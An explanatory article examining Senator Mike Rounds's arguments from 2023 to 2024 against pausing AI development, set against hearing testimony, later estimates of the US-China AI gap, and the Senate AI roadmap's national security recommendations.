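# Mike Rounds on AI in National Security and Competition with China

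## Rounds's case against a pause in AI development, 2023

Mike Rounds is a Republican United States senator from South Dakota and the state's former governor. Since 2023 he has argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in the military and intelligence uses of artificial intelligence (AI), and that pausing AI development would be more dangerous than continuing it. He made this case at a Senate hearing in April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months.

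### Posts and background

Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025) lists Rounds on five Senate committees. Two of them deal with military AI: Armed Services, which writes defense policy, and Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. He has been the top Republican on the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee since John McCain established it in 2017. He was chairman for the first four years, ranking member (the minority party's senior member) for the next four, and chairman again from 2025, according to his office's *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*. He also co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus, an informal bipartisan group.

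Before joining the Senate, Rounds worked in state politics and in an insurance and real estate business, so his contribution to the subject is mostly his access. At the April hearing, he said he had seen both the classified and public reports of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). He complained that secrecy had kept the classified report from the chairmen of other committees who could have used it.

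Congress set up the NSCAI through the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and the commission issued its final report in 2021. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* quotes the commission's warning that the country had not yet grappled with how deeply AI would affect its economy and security. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending, and most provisions on military AI pass through it, including many of the commission's recommendations.

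In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and controls on the machines that make such chips followed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so a country that cannot buy them should at least develop AI more slowly.

### The hearing of April 19, 2023

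At the session transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Rounds spoke after Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired it. Most of Rounds's opening statement was about defending computer networks. He said the changed battlefield predicted in the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy had arrived. AI systems, he said, let military staff analyze traffic across thousands of data points in real time, spot anomalies, patch weaknesses and automate part of the response to an attack, but they also gave adversaries something new to attack. He asked the witnesses how Congress should balance the demand for more research against the calls for a pause.

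Those calls came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its March 2023 letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people had signed by the time the six months ended, according to its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

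When his turn for questions came, Rounds described the signatories as fairly well-respected and then disagreed with them. The greater risk, he said, was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us." He went on: "AI will be the determining factor in all future great power competition." A near-peer competitor is a rival state whose military power approaches that of the United States. Rounds chiefly means China, which he had named as his example in the statement that the Office of Senator Mike Rounds published as *Rounds to Serve as Top Republican on Cybersecurity Subcommittee*. (The quotation in TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.* drops "near-peer," which makes the remark vaguer than it was.)

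Rounds then asked whether anyone could expect competitors to pause, and what would happen if the United States slowed down and they did not. Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND and a former NSCAI commissioner, thought a verifiable international pause "close to impossible" and doubted that democracies would know how to use the time. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data analytics company Palantir, asked what would be different in five months and 29 days. He worried more about whose AI would become the world's standard, since China had already said that generative models must display socialist characteristics. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, called a pause impracticable and expected that the country would lose its say over norms as well as its technical position.

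All three witnesses sided with Rounds on the pause itself. Two of them ran or helped run companies that sell software to the military. That does not make them wrong, but nobody who had signed the letter was there to answer them.

Rounds argued that AI will decide competition between great powers and that rivals will keep developing it whatever the United States does, so an American pause would give away the American lead.

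### Will AI decide great-power competition?

Nobody at the hearing doubted that AI would matter a great deal in war. Matheny testified that China and Russia were pursuing military uses of it, and Sankar had seen Ukrainian forces field new software in days. But no witness offered evidence for the much bigger claim that AI would be "the determining factor in all future" competition.

Some of the testimony suggests that the American military's trouble in 2023 was using the AI that already existed. Lospinoso told the senators that most major American weapons systems were not ready for AI, and that most of the data they generate is lost before anyone collects it. Sankar said the military could not use any cutting-edge language model on a secret network. Matheny recalled that the hard part of Project Maven, a Pentagon program to bring AI into military analysis, had been cleaning up data and connecting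 networks. If so, a six-month halt to training anything beyond GPT-4 would not have changed the problem. It also would not have affected the network-defense tools in Rounds's opening statement, which were already in service.

Frontier models may still be militarily important. A model that finds software flaws better than people do, for example, could matter a lot to a cyber command. But the importance of AI doesn't by itself show that six months of frontier training matters, and Rounds gave no argument that it does.

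### Would rivals stop?

Rounds's argument was stronger on this point. The letter called for a "verifiable" pause but, as Fortune (2023) reported, did not explain how anyone would verify it. Without a way to check, a state that paused would have only its rival's word that the rival had paused too.

The letter called first for companies to pause, and for governments to step in only if the companies refused. The Future of Life Institute described its targets as a very small pool of actors, and Matheny testified that the United States led the field, so much of that pool was presumably American. Matheny was answering a question about an international agreement. A halt by a few labs would have been easier to arrange than that, but it would also have been the one-sided restraint that Rounds feared.

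Later research suggests that Matheny's answer reflected the tools available in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal for a halt led by the United States and China, argues that compliance could be verified because frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so inspectors could start counting chips at a small number of sites.

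The most detailed treatment comes from Matheny's own institution. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, set out six largely independent ways to check what a country does with its AI chips:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips have run
- network taps that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, for comparison with what the operator declared
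- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

States could start on the last three with little preparation, but how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The hardware methods could eventually give much stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers solve a long list of open problems.

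In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not verify rules on data-center computing if they adopted them immediately, but could after roughly five years of serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose checking hardware in data centers and build another data center that both sides trust to run the confidential checks. For AI-enabled weapons, they judged that verification would be very limited today and still limited after five years. These weapons are mobile and secret, and no military wants to open one up for a rival's inspectors.

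The pause letter covered large training runs, which are easier to check, but Rounds was concerned about military advantage, where a rival's promises will stay hard to check for a long time.

Smaller violations are also a problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), current methods can find a large data center, but it is unclear whether they would find a facility the size of a single rack. Limits on chips may also become less effective if researchers learn to do more with fewer of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore catalogues 28 candidate methods for checking restrictions on the research itself, from search warrants to reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use.

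So Matheny's "close to impossible" was a fair description of a pause starting in the spring of 2023, and even in 2026 no government has a proven system ready to use. But it is a weaker reason never to prepare for a pause, and calls to prepare have continued. IFP reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

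Assuming that rivals will not stop can also make them less likely to stop. Baker and colleagues observe that American and Chinese lawmakers both appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country.

### Would six months cost the lead?

The Future of Life Institute had answered Rounds's objection before he spoke, arguing in its FAQ that six months is too short for others to catch up. The hearing gave this some support. Matheny said that the United States was ahead and that China aimed to overtake it by 2030. Lospinoso said the NSCAI expected China to pass the United States within a decade if trends continued. The export controls were also delaying China's access to the best chips. If the United States was several years ahead, a six-month pause would have reduced its lead but not eliminated it.

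But an estimate from the following winter put the lead at only months, which makes a six-month pause look reckless. The pause might also have lasted longer than six months. The Institute conceded in its own FAQ that the safety measures it wanted from the pause would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months," so a senator could reasonably suspect that it would later ask for more time.

Matheny raised a different difficulty, probably the most awkward one for Rounds. Asked by another senator what kept him awake, he named AI-designed cyber and biological weapons, and thought they would most likely come from models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. "I think the strongest argument for a pause," he said, was that American labs needed to fix their cybersecurity. Matheny's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), RAND's overview of the testimony, repeats the passage. If an adversary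 can copy a model soon after a lab finishes it, racing ahead gives the United States less of an advantage than Rounds assumed and may even supply the competitor. Lospinoso similarly said that guarding models gains time but the knowledge eventually gets out, and that the lasting American advantage is data.

Rounds later asked about Chinese surveillance data, the benefits of AI for health care, and immigration, but did not return to the theft problem.

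The case against a pause still allowed for regulation. Matheny wanted a licensing system for large models and their computing power, mandatory reporting of large training runs, and security guarantees before release. Sankar said he would welcome regulation, and Lospinoso thought some was needed, "unfortunately." At the end, Rounds, who is a pilot, compared AI with an autopilot for his constituents: an autopilot flies the course a person has set, while an AI would also decide where to go. Matheny replied that current systems were co-pilots in training and should earn a license before anyone trusted them alone.

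Rounds said that, from the standpoint of American security, falling behind was the "greater" risk, but he did not say how large he thought the letter's risk was. For the letter's supporters, that was the whole question. The Institute wrote that nobody "wins" by building a system that its makers may be unable to control. Rounds's ranking will seem obvious to someone who thinks such systems are far off, but someone who thinks they are near will want to know why the danger counts for less when an American lab creates it.

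### The Nagorno-Karabakh claim

Rounds asked the witnesses to confirm that dozens of countries had already deployed weapons with some degree of AI. His one battlefield example was the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, where he said loitering munitions had chosen what to strike "with no human in the loop," meaning that no person had to approve a strike before it happened. Loitering munitions are expendable drones that circle over an area, detect a target and dive into it. Lospinoso called the statement "exactly accurate," and Sankar and Matheny briefly agreed.

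The claim was not established fact. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), an independent study published the next month, examined three Israeli-made munitions that reports link to Azerbaijan's forces in that war: the Harop, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker. The manufacturers describe all three as having a human in the loop. A Harop operator picks the target from a video image and can call off the attack. A person reportedly inspects the SkyStriker's target first, though an official of its maker described the process as "really just dragging an icon on the screen."

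The manufacturers have an interest in saying so, and Bode and Watts do not simply take their word for it. They found indications that all three weapons could technically strike without human assessment. In one reported ruse, Azerbaijan flew old biplanes by remote control toward Armenian air defenses, and when the radars switched to tracking them, Harops homed in on the signal. Of the recorded cases, this is about the closest to what Rounds described. But it is uncertain how much control operators exercised, and open sources often do not identify which munition made a given strike.

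The part about AI is even weaker. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI technology in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, neither of which is among the three above. Most of the rest relied on older forms of automation. This makes Rounds's example a poor one, but it does not refute his "dozens of countries," because he was talking about weapons in general.

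Like Rounds, Bode and Watts think machines are taking over more of the targeting. They conclude that states need a binding treaty on autonomy in weapons, whereas Rounds argued from the same view that the United States should keep developing AI.

### Sioux Falls and the first Insight Forum

On August 24, 2023, Rounds appeared in Sioux Falls with the rest of South Dakota's congressional delegation, Senator John Thune and Representative Dusty Johnson, at an annual forum hosted by the local chamber of commerce. The state's public broadcaster, SDPB, reported that the three regarded China as the biggest threat to the United States and as "already surpassing the U.S. in AI development." SDPB's daily news summary, *South Dakota's congressional delegation discuss AI, China and national defense* (2023), also attributes these views to the three men jointly.

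Both are a reporter's paraphrase, and neither comes with a quotation from Rounds. The closest direct quotation to the claim that China was already ahead is from Johnson, who said, "In 27 of 31 emerging technologies, they are ahead of us," but did not name AI there. SDPB quotes Rounds explaining how fast computers use large databases to project what will happen next, which he thought could become very powerful for defense and health care. The claim that China was already ahead therefore should not be attributed to him. Since a country that is behind has no lead to give away, the claim would also have fit poorly with his April argument.

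By then Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had brought Rounds into the AI Working Group, with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican. The four ran the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door meetings between senators and outside experts from September to December 2023. A week before the first forum, Rounds told Goss (2023), "We have to stay ahead of the developments in this" (*South Dakota senator eyes guardrails for artificial intelligence amid technology's rapid advancement*).

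He gave opening remarks at that forum on September 13 and moderated its afternoon session. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was among the guests. Elkind (2023) published extracts from the prepared remarks in *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*. In them, Rounds calls AI "one of the main tools of the modern warfighter" and says that America needs to lead in it. This claim is more modest than his April one and easier to defend. Rounds left open how and when Congress should act. He also compared the moment to the calls that produced the Manhattan Project, and asked whether there would have been a bomb program at all if the country had not let Albert Einstein in. He had also cited Einstein at the close of the April hearing, in support of legal immigration for scientists.

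## The national security forum and the Davos remarks, December 2023 and January 2024

The ninth and last AI Insight Forum, on national security, met behind closed doors on the afternoon of December 6, 2023, after a morning forum on "doomsday" scenarios. Rounds was one of the four hosts. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told participants that he would begin with innovation and competition with the Chinese government, and that Rounds, Young and Heinrich would then each moderate a section.

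No transcript of the forum is public. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements by Schumer and the 21 outside participants, but none by Rounds. There is no public record of what he asked in his section, so the evidence for his views that day is what he told reporters.

### Who took part

Ten of the 21 participants came from companies, an investment firm or the aerospace industry's trade association. They included Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and executives from Microsoft, Booz Allen Hamilton, Scale AI and the drone makers Anduril and Shield AI. Five were former officials or officers, among them Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, and Rob Portman, a former Republican senator who co-founded the Senate AI Caucus. Three worked at policy research groups, including Eric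 Schmidt, the former head of Google, who chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The other three came from two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers.

Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, called this forum "perhaps the least balanced" of the nine. Schumer questioned Schmidt first, who, like most of the technology executives, wanted more government money to speed up development. According to Miller, the group spent little time on whether the government should buy more military AI or on the dangers of doing so. Still, three participants were inclined to object, while the April hearing had no such participants.

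### What Rounds told reporters

Rounds named the Department of Energy as an agency outside the Pentagon that could help. Its laboratories work on nuclear weapons, and he said they have "real capabilities" in AI that could also serve defense, according to FedScoop's *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge*. Charles McMillan, a retired director of Los Alamos, one of those laboratories, was among the participants.

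Rounds wanted the Senate's committees to take over the legislative work, saying it was time for them "to actually step in and say what they have an interest in." The hosts had "five or six" bills in mind, but he would not name them. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* quotes him explaining that if the four senators claimed "pride of ownership" at the start, committees would be less willing to accept the bills and work on them. This was probably a sound tactic, but it means his remarks don't show which bills he favored.

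Reporters also asked about the European Union, which was about to settle its AI Act. Rounds was not worried about regulating later than the Europeans. If they treated AI as something to regulate, he said, "they will chase AI development to the United States." He added that the United States should avoid chasing development to its own adversaries the same way.

Rounds made the same argument against regulation that he had made against a pause, that a government that restrains its developers loses them to someone else. He offered no evidence that developers would move. The AI Act also applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer that moved to the United States would still be covered unless it also gave up its European customers.

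### The defense bill for fiscal 2024

Congress was expected to release the final text of that year's NDAA on the evening of the forum. Rounds told reporters, "It's not going to be enough," and said that every later NDAA would have to "begin with AI as part of the focus."

He had already worked on the Senate's version, which passed 86 to 11. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Secures South Dakota Victories in Senate NDAA* separates what he secured through floor amendments from what he merely supported. The AI and data items it credits to him would have required:

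- an analysis of AI-related vulnerabilities by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer
- an AI "bug bounty" program, which pays outsiders to report flaws
- new authorities for that same officer and a reorganized governing council
- a report on how to improve data sharing across the Defense Department
- a report by financial regulators on AI in their industry

The items he only supported included a prize competition for tools that detect and watermark AI-generated material, and AI tools for tracking foreign and other information campaigns.

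These provisions were in the Senate's bill, and negotiators from the two chambers could still change them, so some may not have become law. "Secured" is his office's word for his part. The list still shows what he was working on, though it is modest and consists mostly of studies, reports and reorganization. The data-sharing report at least addressed a problem that the April witnesses had raised.

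Rounds's plan to start each year's NDAA with AI followed established practice. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, Portman (2023) told the forum that the AI Caucus's reliance on the NDAA showed how closely AI policy and national security are connected. He also urged the Senate to pass a bill by Heinrich, Young, Cory Booker and Rounds to create a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and other tools for researchers outside the big technology companies.

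### Schumer's consensus and the objections

Schumer liked to end each forum by naming points of agreement. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, gave three:

1. American leadership in AI gives the country an advantage that can strengthen its national security.
2. Keeping that lead requires "robust investments" in the defense AI industry, including more money for research, development and procurement.
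3. China is the only country that can compete with the United States on AI innovation, so no effort to advance AI for national security can ignore it.

These are Schumer's conclusions, and he did not attribute them to anyone in particular. Rounds would probably have accepted all three, given what he had said since April.

The second point overstates the agreement. Matthew Biggs, the engineers' union president, objected when executives asked the government to "make big bets on AI." He reminded them that they were discussing billions in taxpayers' money, and wanted strict oversight of the spending. He also wanted people involved in every national security decision and the government's core capabilities kept in-house. Karp told Axios that spending on defense AI should rise "dramatically," to one percent of the Pentagon's budget.

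The ACLU and the Brennan Center objected instead to the exemptions that federal AI rules give the military and the spy agencies. The Brennan Center's statement listed several, including national security carve-outs in the Advancing American AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and exemptions that free some agencies from having to list how they use AI. The ACLU called this a "two-tiered approach," with robust safeguards for most of the government and sweeping exemptions for defense and intelligence. Patrick Toomey, its representative at the forum, said that enforceable safeguards for civil rights and civil liberties "have barely taken shape." The Defense Department had made ethical commitments on AI, but Miller notes that they were voluntary.

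Flournoy told Miller that nobody was talking about adopting AI "willy nilly." She said the question was how to scale up as quickly as the military responsibly could. She called the Pentagon's ethical principles a "gating question" behind the whole discussion.

That does not answer Toomey's question about what happens when an agency fails to follow its principles, though it may well be a fair account of what people in the room intended. Outsiders cannot enforce a voluntary commitment, and secrecy makes it hard for them even to learn of a violation. Rounds did not discuss the exemptions in his public remarks that day.

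### A lead of "months"

Six weeks later, at the January 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, Rounds said the United States measures its lead over "near-peer adversaries" in months, according to Ziady's CNN report *Months count in the race to stay ahead of China on AI*. The Biden administration had tightened its chip export controls the previous October, and Rounds said this had gained the United States "a few more months." He explained that the rules slow development in other countries while the United States continues.

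Rounds gave no number or source. As a member of the Intelligence Committee, he may have seen classified estimates, but nobody can check his statement against those. Public estimates of the gap exist, and some go back to 2023.

A lead in months is the time between release dates. If an American model comes out in January and the first Chinese model to match its ability comes out in August, the lead is seven months. It is harder to decide when two models are equally able.

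CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves the task half the time. CAISI ran many models on many tasks, found the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, and compared the models' abilities with their release dates. In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was roughly eight months older.

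CAISI repeated the exercise for a newer Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that cover only cybersecurity. Some of these estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, but they are still relevant to China because the open-weight models tested were Chinese.

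| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, quoted by Clark | both of those models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

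So Rounds was right to measure the lead in months, though he may have made it sound smaller than it was. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* uses a chart from Epoch AI that shows a gap of about 26 index points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The lead when he spoke was therefore probably near the upper end of Epoch AI's range, around a year. A six-month pause in 2023 would have used up a large part of that lead, but not all of it.

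### Has China caught up?

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and several commentators concluded that the United States had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

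Other assessments were more cautious. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought it was at least four months behind overall and guessed six.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, compared with eight on CAISI's. It scored 90% on a public set of hard science questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A test can't show much of a gap when every good model does well on it, and developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The unpublished tests are therefore better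 evidence, and they support the longer estimates.

The same problem affects Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The 2.7% is a difference in scores, which can be small even when one country's models are several months behind the other's.

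When models improve quickly, a short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so its odds were roughly twelve times better. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, but that "the months are denser now."

### What the chip rules bought

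Rounds's claim about the export controls is harder to test than his claim about the lead, because measuring how many months the controls added to the lead requires knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them. He also spoke only three months after the October tightening, when few if any models could have shown its effect. The gap narrowed over the following year while the controls were in force, but that does not prove they failed, since it might have narrowed faster without them. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and named the controls as one of several pressures on them.

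Another pressure was a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. SCSP cites Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese firms collected at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, though SCSP also credits Chinese engineers with advances of their own. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that this changes what the American lead means. Some Chinese progress comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and some from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. If American labs slowed down, the second kind would probably slow too, so a senator can't tell from the size of today's gap how fast China would close it during a pause.

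These estimates also don't measure military strength. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, not what either country's armed forces have built or used. Rounds said at Davos that the advantage would go to the country whose armed services have "employed" AI. If the Pentagon takes two years to put a new model on its classified networks and the Chinese military takes one, the Chinese military would be four months ahead despite an eight-month American lead at release.

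## The national security recommendations of the May 2024 roadmap

On May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum, the four hosts published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the roadmap. They signed it together as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, so nothing in it can be attributed to Rounds alone.

The roadmap is nonbinding advice from four senators to the Senate's committees. Most recommendations start with a verb such as "encourages," "supports" or "recognizes," and in many the senators only ask a committee to "consider" or "explore" something. Most of the defense material is in a list of spending priorities in the opening chapter on innovation and in the closing chapter on national security.

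### What Rounds said at the release

In the group's press release, which Giant FM reposted as *Over The Past Year, Young, Schumer, Rounds, & Heinrich Reveal Bipartisan Roadmap*, Rounds spoke of using AI to bring prosperity while "mitigating potential long-term risks." He looked forward to the committees taking up the work through "regular order," the usual process for considering bills. His statement did not mention China or the military.

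Rounds told reporters that China spends "probably about 10 times more than we do on AI development" and is "in a hurry," according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). Jalonick's *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (2024) reports that he also argued better weapons systems could help the United States avoid a war.

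Rounds gave no source for the tenfold figure and did not say whether he meant government spending or all spending. US agencies spent about $3 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2023, according to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024). If he meant that kind of government spending, his figure implies that China was spending about $30 billion. The claim is very hard to believe if he also meant private spending, because American companies and investors were putting far more into AI than Chinese ones.

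### The money

The senators wanted Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible, and to use emergency spending to get there. They took the figure from the NSCAI. The commission estimated that agencies had spent about $1 billion on such research in fiscal 2020 and proposed doubling the amount every year for five years:

$1 billion → $2 billion → $4 billion → $8 billion → $16 billion → $32 billion

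The target year was 2026, according to Michigan Public (2024). Rounds had already cited the last three steps in October 2023, after the second Insight Forum. Henshall (2023) reported in TIME that he called for $8 billion the next year, then $16 billion, then $32 billion. Working backward, the plan needed $4 billion in 2023. Agencies spent about $3 billion, and only $1.8 billion of that went to work with AI at its core. Congress had also capped spending for the next two fiscal years, so even the $8 billion step was unlikely without an emergency bill. (Jalonick describes the request as $32 billion over three years, but the senators asked for that much each year.)

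The senators named no sum for defense but supported funding "commensurate with" the threats, risks and opportunities. Schumer told reporters that the defense share would be "probably about as large as the non-defense," which would have brought the total to about $64 billion a year.

The non-defense money probably would not have done much for a lead measured in months. Companies build nearly all the leading models. In 2023 industry produced 51 notable machine learning models and government produced two, according to Stanford University figures in the Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). Most of the $32 billion would have gone to science agencies and national laboratories, which train people and fund work that companies neglect. This work takes many years to produce results, and researchers publish much of it where Chinese laboratories can read it too. Rounds said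 the money would "pay dividends" in the long term, which is a stronger reason to spend it than the race with China.

One item in the non-defense list bears directly on China. The senators wanted BIS to have more staff and modern data software so that it could enforce the export controls faster.

### Priorities for defense spending

The defense list has a dozen items. These are the main ones:

| Priority | What would change |
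|---|---|
| Testbeds and evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear arsenal | Weapons experts could use classified knowledge to check whether a model helps people build a nuclear weapon. |
| Secure and trustworthy algorithms for autonomy in military platforms | Drones, ships and vehicles could do more without constant steering, and the Pentagon would pay for reliability as well as new functions. |
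| Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a network linking the armed services | A commander in one service could act on what another service's sensors detect. |
| Ways to store and share sensor data across programs, including highly restricted ones | Developers could train AI on data that separate programs now keep to themselves. |
| Supercomputers and AI staff inside the Defense Department | The department would depend less on contractors. |
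| AUKUS Pillar 2, the technology half of a security pact among Australia, Britain and the United States | The three countries could develop military AI together. |

The data recommendation addresses the loss of weapons data, a problem that Lospinoso raised in April 2023 and that a better model from a commercial lab would not fix. But secret programs deliberately keep their data separate, and pooling it would let a spy steal more from one place.

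CJADC2 drew the most specific criticism. The Future of Life Institute warned that a central system for nearly all military functions would create a single point of failure. It wanted Congress to keep nuclear launch systems separate from the network by law. It also wanted a ban on any military AI system with less than 99.999% accuracy, a standard it took from Craig Martell, the Pentagon's former AI chief. That standard, which allows one error in 100,000, is reasonable for a system that reads serial numbers but much harder to apply to one that advises a commander, because people often disagree about what the right advice was.

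### Autonomous weapons

The national security chapter is more cautious than Rounds's argument for racing, most clearly on lethal autonomous weapons. The senators asked committees to assess whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy on these weapons into law, or to require notifications when the military develops or deploys them.

The policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a Congressional Research Service analyst, who explains that a person may assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates by itself. The policy therefore does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials normally must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive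 these reviews for an urgent military need.

Codifying the policy would hold American forces to it whatever China did, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but only Congress can change a law. That is the kind of one-sided restraint Rounds had warned about, though it would be a mild case because the Pentagon already accepts the rule. The Future of Life Institute wanted Congress to go further and require "meaningful human control," so that a person's approval could not become a formality. The senators took no position and left the decision to the committees.

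### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the senators noted that it has no agreed definition or threshold and acknowledged "significant" uncertainty about it. They asked committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and base a policy on the answers.

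To do this, the committees would have to compare the risks, which Rounds did not do in April 2023. But the senators kept the competitive argument, and also asked committees to consider legislation to strengthen the intelligence agencies' monitoring of rivals' AI, including work toward AGI.

The Future of Life Institute argued that Congress should not wait for a definition of AGI before regulating the most advanced systems, because risk rises gradually as models become more capable. This is a good objection, since a committee could argue over the definition for years while companies released several generations of models.

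### Secret models and controlled chips

The senators also asked for a test to determine when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Their example was how the Department of Energy treats Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that finished a model might be unable to sell it, publish it or let employees without clearances work on it.

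This responds to Matheny's warning about stolen models. It would also heavily burden the companies that Rounds relies on to keep the lead. The senators did not say where the line should be.

The senators also asked for a framework for deciding "when, or if" to extend export controls to powerful AI systems. Such controls could stop a company from selling a closed model to a Chinese customer, but they would do little about a model that anyone can already download. For that reason, the Future of Life Institute wanted Congress to count open publication as an export.

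The senators also asked committees to examine security mechanisms inside the chips, which could report a chip's location or disable it if it were smuggled abroad. The institute wanted BIS to license exports of high-end chips only if the chips had such features. It argued that the features would also let the United States sell more chips for harmless uses, and that they would be cheap to add because leading chips already contain much of the necessary hardware. That may be too optimistic, since RAND's 2025 working paper on verification raises doubts about hardware safeguards. Rounds later addressed chips in his own bill.

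### Cyber operations, staff, biology and energy

The chapter's only sentence on cyber operations, Rounds's specialty, recommends that committees write legislation "bolstering the use of AI in U.S. cyber capabilities." It gives no details about what the legislation would change.

The senators wanted career paths for AI engineers in the military and the spy agencies, faster security clearances, and more ways to enter the armed forces at a senior level. Experienced engineers could then join without starting near the bottom or waiting months to begin work. The senators also asked the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to work with AI companies to prevent leaks. A model can repeat secrets from its training data. It may also be able to reconstruct a secret from many public fragments, which is harder to prevent because no single fragment is classified.

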